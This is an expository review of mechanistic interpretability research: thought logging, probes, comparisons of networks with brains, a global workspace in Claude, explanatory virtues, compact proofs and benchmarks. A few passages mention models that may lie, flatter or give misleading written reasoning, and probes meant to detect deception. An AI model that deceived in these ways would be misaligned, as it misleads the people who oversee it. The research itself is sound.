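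Harding's caution about tasks seems wise for monitoring, because a direction that represents deception when a model plays a game may not do so when it writes code. Researchers should test each use separately before they claim a general representation.

### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even a correct label usually identifies only a concept. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing the proposition "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters which propositional attitude the model has, meaning whether it believes the proposition, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. For example, a model that expects a war is very different from one that aims to start one.

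Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability and proposes "thought logging" as its long-term challenge. A thought log would list a model's most important attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

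The project resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone could work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Researchers have nearly all such facts about a network, though nobody has them all about a person. Chalmers distinguishes active judgements, which a network would hold in its activations, from inactive beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. A log based on activations could therefore miss a goal until something triggered it.

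Chalmers finds that existing methods provide pieces of a log but leave large gaps. Researchers found where a model seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed the city to Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not produced a robust belief.

Probes have done better in artificial settings. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that they could use probes to tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they edited the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network's moves changed to suit the new position. This is good evidence that the network had a model of the board. But researchers have to choose in advance which proposition each probe covers, and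 they can train it only if they know when that proposition is true.

Feng and colleagues went further by combining probes. Some detect names and countries, and another matches each name to its country, using a part of the activations where linked items have similar values. This let them recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", though only in a very restricted setting.

SAEs don't need a list of propositions in advance, but most of their features seem to be concepts at best. Some may not even be concepts. A feature that is active when a model flatters people may reflect a tendency to flatter, even if the model has no concept of flattery. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but it can be incomplete or misleading.

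The tool Anthropic used to turn Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text is closer to a thought log than anything Chalmers reviewed, because it can produce propositions that nobody had thought to test for. But each proposition still needs independent confirmation.

The hardest gap to fill is attitudes other than belief. Researchers could train probes on Othello because they knew where the pieces were, but they have no independent record of a model's goals from which to train a probe for goals. Chalmers discusses several further obstacles:

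- There is no complete theory of what gives a state its content, though Chalmers expects partial theories to be enough for some systems and some attitudes.
- A system may have infinitely many attitudes. Anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, raining or Tuesday, and so on. A log would have to select the active or important ones.
- Content may depend on the outside world. On a planet with a different liquid that looked just like water, the same internal state might be about that liquid. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment where possible, and otherwise using a description such as "the clear liquid around here".
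- AI systems may not have minds, and so may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Chalmers avoids this problem with a broader notion that does not require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target.

The broader notion is enough for predicting what a system will do, which is most of what safety researchers need, but applying it still requires evidence. In some early studies, researchers claimed to have found a model's beliefs because probes could distinguish true statements from false ones. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if it guides behaviour in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and intervened on the states to test whether they affected the model's answers.

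Detecting lies also requires evidence about intentions. A probe might show that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it, but the same mismatch would appear if the model were writing fiction, playing a role or telling a joke.

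## Whether explaining a network explains human thought

Interpretability researchers borrow ideas from the study of minds, and some hope to repay the debt. Language models do many things that until recently only people could do, so someone who finds out how a model plans a rhyme may also have learned how a poet does it. Whether they have depends on which of these claims they are making:

- Interpretability research and cognitive science seek the same kind of explanation.
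- Networks and brains share mechanisms.
- A network can show how a human ability is possible, even if people achieve it differently.

Williams and colleagues argue that both fields look for mechanisms. Comparing explanations is enough to check this claim, and those of the adding network and the roundworm's retreat support it. But the claim is modest, because two fields can both explain things by their parts without one teaching us about the other's subject. Cardiologists and car mechanics both explain things this way, but studying cars doesn't help us understand the heart.

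The claim that a network and people share a mechanism requires more evidence. The two must have corresponding parts that do corresponding things, and interfering with those parts must have similar effects. A network can show how an ability is possible only if it really has the ability and acquired it with no more help than people get. If it meets both conditions, anyone who thought the ability required something the network lacks was wrong.

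### How closely a model has to match the brain

Kaplan and Craver (2011) set a strict standard for shared mechanisms in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They argue that a model explains an ability only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism responsible, and the relations between its variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

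One example Kaplan and Craver discuss is a task in which people wag their two index fingers in alternation, then suddenly switch to wagging them in unison as they speed up. A 1985 equation predicts the switch well, but its main variable is the relative timing of the fingers. Nothing in it corresponds to the nerves or brain regions that cause the switch, so Kaplan and Craver count it as a description rather than an explanation. They allow models to simplify, but a transformer's residual stream has no obvious counterpart in the brain.

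Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, propose a looser standard. They point out that even two people's brains do not match cell by cell, so neuroscientists compare them by finding a simple mathematical map, such as a weighted sum, from the activity in one brain to the activity in the other. Cao and Yamins would apply the same kind of map to a model and a brain, and would accept the model if it matches a brain about as well as another brain does. They also require a description detailed enough to run, for example one that takes in a picture and produces a response.

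This standard is reasonable because, under a literal reading of the strict one, one person's brain could not explain another's. But it depends heavily on which stimuli researchers use for the comparison.

### Predicting brain activity

In a typical comparison, researchers show a network and a person or animal the same pictures or sentences. They fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to the response of each brain cell, or each spot in a brain scan, and test it on new stimuli. Brain recordings are noisy, so the score is usually a share of what a perfect model could predict:

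$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{variation the network predicts}}{\text{variation that is not noise}}$$

If 40% of the variation is noise and the network predicts 30% of the total, it scores 30/60, or 50%.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues got about that score in 2014 for cells in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. They had trained the network only to recognise objects. Its last layer best predicted the high-level area, and an earlier layer predicted an earlier stage of the monkeys' visual system. Nobody had fitted the network itself to the brain, so this is respectable evidence of similar processing.

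The results for language looked even better. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in one set of brain scans. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined this kind of result in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Earlier researchers had often split their data at random, so one scan could land in the training set and another made moments later in the test set. Because brain activity changes slowly, a simple variable that recorded only which scans were close in time predicted the activity better than the language models did. Networks with random weights had also scored surprisingly well, but they explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already explained.

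Separately trained networks also come to resemble one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models with language models by checking whether pictures that were close together in a vision model had captions that were close together in a language model. Better language models matched vision models more closely, which suggests that both were learning the same facts about the world. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match.

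Convergence matters here because if a task has only one good solution, the brain has probably found it too. Cao and Yamins expect harder tasks to have fewer solutions. But the argument depends on the learners being independent, and current networks share much of their training data and design. Two systems can also represent the same things and use them differently. The rival accounts of the card-shuffling networks, for example, described the same representations being used in different ways.

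### When prediction and mechanism come apart

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that brain scores can be high for the wrong reasons. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things nearly always have a cat's texture, so a network that responds to texture will predict the activity of a brain region that responds to shape.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, using pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% of a standard network's. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many other controlled psychology experiments, on illusions, the grouping of lines and the relations between an object's parts, and found that networks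 accounted for almost none of the results.

Some commentators replied that these are failures of particular networks, and that researchers can build others. They have some support from a much larger vision model that Google presented in 2023, which chose the shape 87% of the time. But researchers found that improvement by using the controlled experiment, so the result supports Bowers and colleagues' advice about method, although it weakens their verdict on networks.

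In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin described the underlying mistake, which is to infer that a network works as the brain does because its outputs match the brain's. A network that worked as the brain does would produce matching outputs, but so could one that worked differently, just as a clock without a pendulum can keep the same time as a pendulum clock.

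As a point of logic this is undeniable, but scientists rarely have proof, and a match can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how often a network with a different mechanism would match as well. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely, and a network with the brain's mechanism would pass a test 90% of the time. If other networks would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of a shared mechanism only from 50% to 53%:

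$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} = 0.53$$

If other networks would pass only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. The elephant-skinned cat is a better test than a thousand ordinary photographs because networks that rely on texture fail it.

### Centaur

Centaur is the largest attempt to predict human behaviour with a language model. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. They wrote out each person's session as text and trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict the choices, training only a small set of added weights.

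Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than the original Llama did. It also beat the models psychologists had built for particular tasks in all but one of the experiments Binz and colleagues compared. It still did well when they changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Its activations also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, though nobody had trained it on brain data.

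Critics soon found ways in which Centaur was unlike a person. Bowers and colleagues reported in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* that it could recall 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always give the same letter. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original description, so it may have been relying on patterns in the sequence of choices. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let it make a whole series of choices by itself, its behaviour drifted away from people's. Predicting one choice at a time is easier because the model sees what the person actually did before each choice.

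Centaur therefore predicts well within the range of its data and poorly in some cases outside it, as one would expect of a model that had not learned the human mechanism. Even perfect prediction would not by itself explain human thought.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find an explanation in one case, where people chose between two products using experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model did not, reasoning that these were predictable and so showed how much the simple model had left to explain. They then used these choices to revise the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The explanation is the revised simple model, which a psychologist can read and test.

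### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic reported a more specific resemblance. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds very little at once, and its contents are what people can report and reason about.

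Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with what the model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is the one that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons. It measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final layer at that position or a later one, *t*′, and averages the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

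$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix *J* converts a layer's activations into the form used by the final layer. *W*ᵤ is the model's matrix for scoring tokens, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output, now or later.

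The averaging separates a concept from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose that, in three texts, a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3, and changes the score of "eight" by 6, −3 and 0. In the first text, the direction raises "eight" more than "spider", but on average it raises "spider" by 2 and "eight" by only 1.

Each token has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the combinations of a few of these directions, usually up to 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer.

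The most informative experiments are swaps, in which the researchers exchange the amounts of two directions and leave everything else alone. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such prompts. Other swaps show that the model does not use the J-space for everything. In this example, the model had read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French":

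| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, the model could still judge the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

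The J-space also has limited room. After reading a list of unrelated words, the model held only about six of them there across all layers, and one or two at any single layer. It also seems to settle on one interpretation at a time. When the researchers fed the model a blend of two countries' embeddings, the activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations jumped to one country or the other.

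Gurnee and colleagues make a large claim about minds in general: under the right pressures, this way of organising access to information is "a solution that learning systems converge on". They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and they do not say it has the whole architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain.

### How researchers on consciousness replied

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark and suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible thinking. They have an obvious interest in the theory's success, but they also list important differences between the brain and the model. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and sustain themselves, whereas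 a single pass through a transformer runs in one direction. They also expect the brain to have special workspace cells with long fibres, while the J-space consists of directions in ordinary parts of the network that carry other information too.

Such details are highly relevant to whether Claude explains the brain, though Dehaene and Naccache consider them largely irrelevant to whether a machine can be conscious. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, Claude does not explain the brain, because its parts do not correspond to the brain's. Nobody can yet apply Cao and Yamins's standard, because Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the J-space with any brain recordings.

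The comparison has been more useful as a source of experiments. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test in which people have to avoid an obvious answer, a task that seems to require conscious control. Anthropic gave Claude a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the first task, but made the model fail to avoid France about five times as often in the second. Research on models may also suggest questions about the brain. Dehaene and Naccache now want to know whether cells at the front of the brain store conscious contents as overlapping directions, as the J-space does.

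In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, find strong evidence that Claude has some representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. They see no evidence of the separate specialised processors that a workspace is supposed to connect. They add that the lens picks out directions with large effects on the output, so it is less surprising than it seems that many parts of the model respond to them.

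The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar point much more forcefully in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He argues that if a theory equates consciousness with what a system can report, and reports are also the evidence for consciousness, then nothing could count against the theory. He also cites an early analysis of open models, done outside Anthropic, that did not find the sharp division into input, workspace and output layers that Gurnee and colleagues saw in Sonnet 4.5.

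The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who concludes that Claude is conscious. It is less damaging to the claims about function, because the experiments behind them could have failed. The definition of the lens does not guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" will produce a 6, or that swapping "Spanish" for "French" will leave the next sentence in Spanish. Nanda, who wrote another of the invited commentaries, replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. The exact boundaries of the J-space are less certain. The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey got more reliable readings by fitting a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and largely discarding the noisy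 clusters.

### What follows from training on human text

Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes any resemblance to people harder to interpret. A system trained to predict what people write will tend to match their behaviour whatever its mechanism. In the earlier calculation, this raises the chance that a network with a different mechanism would pass the test, so a pass is weaker evidence. Llama's training text probably also included descriptions of many classic psychology experiments, so Centaur may partly have been reproducing results from that text.

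The same problem affects the claim that learning systems converge on a workspace. People and Claude are not independent cases, because much of Claude's training text consists of people reporting their thoughts and reasoning step by step. A stronger test would be to look for a workspace in a system that never saw human text, such as a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Researchers would have to adapt the lens to read out moves instead of words.

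Inferences from people to networks can also fail. Psychologists treat a person's report of an experience as evidence that the person had it, but a model could have learned to write such reports from examples. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from the early part of the workspace, Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described how a stranger felt on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the change in Claude's self-descriptions doesn't show that they had depended on an inner experience.

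Human text is less of a problem for showing how an ability is possible, since children also learn language from other people. The difficulty here is the amount of text, since a child meets roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (2022) that a network can show that children don't need some piece of innate knowledge, but only if it learns without that knowledge and without other advantages that children lack.

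Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on 100 million words or fewer. The best entry in the first year could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as models trained on trillions of words, though it went over its text many more times than any child could. That is good evidence that a modest amount of language contains much of the information needed to learn grammar. Researchers would still have to study children to find out whether they extract this information in the same way as the model.

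## Judging an explanation by its own quality

It helps to know whether an explanation of a network is good before applying it to human thought or using it to make a model safer. An explanation can pass the tests of faithfulness and still be a poor one. For example, a researcher could explain a network by writing out every multiplication and addition it does on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that this "straightforward explanation" is perfectly accurate and meets all four of their conditions for a mechanistic explanation. But it is as complicated as the network, so hardly anyone would understand the network better after reading it.

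### The virtues of an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a property an explanatory virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. They collect such properties from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. These are the main ones:

| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the data that researchers already had |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions, such as that objects fall at 9.8 m/s² and not just that they fall |
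| Prior plausibility | It fits what researchers already know |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself |
| Unification | It ties together observations that seemed separate |
| Simplicity | It is short or uses few parts |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that researchers did not have when they proposed it |
| Falsifiability | Some possible result would refute it |
| Hardness to vary | Nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary evidence |
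| Lawfulness | It draws on general principles that hold for many networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define most of these mathematically. For unification, they start with what they call co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation *E* predicts several observations together than one at a time. For two observations:

$$\text{co-explanation} = \log_2 \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)}$$

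Suppose a model loses two abilities after some extra training. One explanation is that both depended on the same attention head, which had a 50% chance of being damaged, so the probability of losing both is 0.5. A rival explanation is that each ability had its own head, with a separate 50% chance of damage, so the probability of losing both is 0.25. Under either explanation, the probability of losing any one ability is 0.5, but the shared-head explanation has a co-explanation of log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit, while the separate-heads explanation has 0 bits. Unification is the average co-explanation over all the data expected if the explanation were true. Induction heads are one of the field's few examples of a unifying explanation, since there is evidence that models reuse them for many tasks.

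Hardness to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could deal with an awkward observation by adding another small circle to a planet's path. To penalise such repairs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi subtract an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy:

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - \text{complexity}(E)$$

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. If an exception takes 10 bits to state but improves the fit by only 3 bits, adding it lowers the score by 7.

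These formulas need an explanation that gives each possible observation a probability, and few mechanistic explanations do. The account of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary", for instance, identifies heads and what each one does, but does not give the probability of any activation. In practice, Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade methods with a three-level rubric, and the grades depend on judgement.

### Where the virtues conflict

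More accurate explanations are usually less simple, as Hendrycks and Hiscott warned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations that no other explanation beats in both accuracy and simplicity. This eliminates bad explanations but leaves a range of good ones, from short and rough to long and exact, and the choice among those depends on what the explanation is for.

Unification can also mislead people. Conspiracy theories unify many facts, including odd ones that the official account leaves out, and they fit those facts well, but they are weak because they require so many extra assumptions. In science, unifying two good theories can introduce a contradiction, as physicists found with quantum mechanics and general relativity.

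Even simplicity conflicts with itself, because there are several ways to measure it. An SAE normally counts as simple if it uses few features at a time. In 2024 Ayonrinde and two colleagues proposed counting the bits needed to write the description down. Suppose one SAE has 1,024 features, so that naming a feature takes 10 bits, and another has about a million, so that it takes 20. Recording how strongly a feature is present takes 4 bits more. If the smaller SAE describes an activation with three features and the larger one does it with two, the costs are:

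$$3 \times (10 + 4) = 42 \text{ bits}, \qquad 2 \times (20 + 4) = 48 \text{ bits}$$

The larger SAE scores better on the number of features but worse on the number of bits. Counting bits therefore gives researchers a reason to stop enlarging the dictionary, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits also avoids unwanted feature splitting.

### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. By these standards, they find a fault in every method they examine. Sorting inputs into clusters gives a simple, testable summary of a network, but it does not trace causes. SAEs are accurate and testable but too easy to vary, because some of their features hardly affect the model's output, so a researcher can add or drop them freely. Circuits do well on accuracy and on tracing causes,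 but researchers mostly study them one at a time, without asking how circuits for related tasks share parts or which circuits to expect in a new network.

They rate compact proofs most highly. Jaburi helped develop that method, so the rating is not independent, but the reasons for it are easy to check. The method measures accuracy and simplicity directly, and it rarely gives a useful result unless the explanation is right about causes.

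### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and proved that each program's bound is always correct. An explanation of how the network works lets a program skip some of the computation, but the program must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A better explanation therefore gives a higher bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less.

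Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.9% accuracy. The explanation of how they work is short. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it and copies whatever it attends to, so the network nearly always outputs the largest number.

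The interesting proofs lie between two extremes. Anyone can prove with no work that the accuracy is at least 0%. Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs gives a brute-force proof of the exact accuracy, without any understanding of how the network works.

One proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Take the input 10, 50, 20, 30. The largest number is 50, the last is 30, and the other two are 10 and 20. A mixture of 10 and 20 cannot cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right on all the related inputs that contain only one of them, such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30, it must also be right on the original. The program then has to check only combinations of three numbers. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, which allows many small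 numbers to be treated as a group.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0% | None |
| Combinations of two numbers, using the whole explanation | 70% | About 2 million |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95% | About 34 million |
| Brute force | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |

Checking three numbers at a time thus takes about four million times less work than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what these networks do. The 30 points lost in the shorter proof show how much the explanation simplifies. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation.

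The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. If a program finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately, the guarantee can be lower than it needs to be, because the two worst cases might never happen on the same input. Gross and colleagues found a way to reduce this problem, which raised one guarantee from 35% to 70% with roughly the same amount of computation. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found a good proof. The same doubt applies to the rival explanation of the card-shuffling networks, which gave a guarantee of 0%.

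Scaling the method up is difficult because worst cases accumulate. Suppose 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of up to 1, in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total will usually be around 10 or less. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 100. If the right answer leads the next one by 50, the network is almost always correct, but the proof cannot guarantee that it ever is. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one attention head. When they simplified the matrices behind the attention scores one by one, rather than simplifying their product, the worst-case error they calculated was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

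They suggest settling for an estimate of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, is pursuing that idea. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of using a model's structure to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it do so. Testing can easily miss such failures if they are rare. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the problem 99% of the time. An estimate would be less certain than a proof, but it would not have to assume the worst case for every unexplained error.

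### Benchmarks for the methods

Researchers can also judge the methods that produce explanations by trying several on the same problems. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this. It uses the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, and for the Mary and John task it contains names that do not appear in the public data, so a method that only suits particular names should do badly.

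In one half of the benchmark, a method has to find circuits. It ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. At each size *k*, it calculates faithfulness from *m*, the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers:

$$f_k = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

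Mueller and colleagues then combine the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f_k\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f_k|\, dk$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, and 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 140% contributes 1.4 to CPR and an error of 0.4 to CMD, so a circuit that outperforms the model is no longer mistaken for an accurate one.

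The best method overall was a form of attribution patching called EAP-IG-inputs. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by how sensitive the output is to it. EAP-IG-inputs repeats this estimate at several points between the two inputs and averages the results. On the Mary task it reached a CMD of 0.01 in Llama, compared with 0.74 for connections ranked at random. It did worse on the harder science questions, with a CMD of 0.22.

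These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, which is not quite the same as whether it is the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a network they had trained to use a known circuit. They measured how often a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. Patching every connection individually had been the best method for the Mary task in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02. On the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44. A method closely related to the overall winner scored highest, at 0.81. Mueller and colleagues think individual patching may have done badly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone. One such network is not enough to conclude much about any one method, but the result is a reason not to treat a good CMD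 as proof that a circuit is correct.

In the other half of the benchmark, a method has to find where a model stores a given variable. One hypothesis is that models add as children do, by carrying a one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a method has found the activations that store the carry, replacing those activations in the first sum with the ones from the second should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

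Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations, generally did best. For the position of the correct answer in the easier science questions, its predictions for Google's Gemma 2 were right 76% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63% when choosing from the model's original coordinates and 54% when choosing from SAE features. This method has an advantage because it is the only one of the three that uses the hypothesis to build its features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any single number in a hidden vector. Their result mostly concerns the residual stream, so it does not settle whether SAEs are better than MLP neurons.

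No method found a convincing representation of the carry. In Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance, and the best result in Llama was 65%. The methods may have failed, but Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not represent the carry at all. A benchmark can rank methods fairly only if its answers are right, and for trained language models those answers are hypotheses.

### Scoring a description

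Much of the field's output consists of short descriptions of neurons or features, far too many for people to check by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the job. They had GPT-4 write a description of a neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The better the predictions, the better the description. Suppose a neuron reads the words "Denver beats nearby Boulder":

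| | Denver | beats | nearby | Boulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "Denver" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "cities in Colorado" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The real activations average 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 72. The squared errors add up to 36 for the first description and 16 for the second. The first description therefore predicts 50% of the variation (1 − 36/72), and the second predicts 78% (1 − 16/72).

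Adding "but more weakly for Boulder" would improve the score again, and a long enough list of exceptions could make it perfect. A fair score would penalize the extra words, as the formula for hardness to vary does.

Easier tests can make descriptions look better than they are. The judge model that Tigges and colleagues used to test descriptions, for example, was right 95% of the time. Suppose a judge is that reliable both on passages that make a neuron fire strongly and on those that don't, and only one passage in 1,000 makes it fire strongly. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire strongly, but it would also pick out about 5,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its choices would be right.

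All of these tests check when a neuron fires, but a good description must also say what the neuron contributes to the output, as the "John" neuron in Llama showed. Tigges and colleagues' harder test, which feeds predicted activations back into the model, comes closer to checking both.

### How much of a model do researchers understand?

In October 2026, Cammarata claimed that researchers can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. This seems to conflict with Jacob Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01% for the leading models. According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton added that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

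Both claims can be true, because someone can describe every neuron in a network without knowing what the network does. In the earlier example with two inputs, neuron P is 1 if at least one input is 1, and neuron Q is 1 if both are. These descriptions are complete and exact, so 100% of the neurons are understood. But P and Q can be in three states (both 0, only P at 1, or both 1), and the output could be 0 or 1 in each, so eight different networks fit the descriptions. One detects whether the inputs differ, another detects whether they match, and another always outputs 0.

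In a network this small, anyone could read the last few weights and see which of the eight it is. In a large model, the contributions of a great many neurons combine, so gaps in the descriptions compound quickly. Suppose researchers have correctly described 90% of the neurons, and the gaps fall at random. If a prediction depends on 20 neurons, the chance that all of them are described is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 100 neurons, far fewer than a large model needs for each token, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.003%, which is already below Hilton's figure.

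This calculation is harsh, because many of the missing neurons would hardly affect the answer, and an account with gaps can still be useful. But it shows that the share of neurons explained can differ greatly from the share of predictions fully explained. Cammarata also accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

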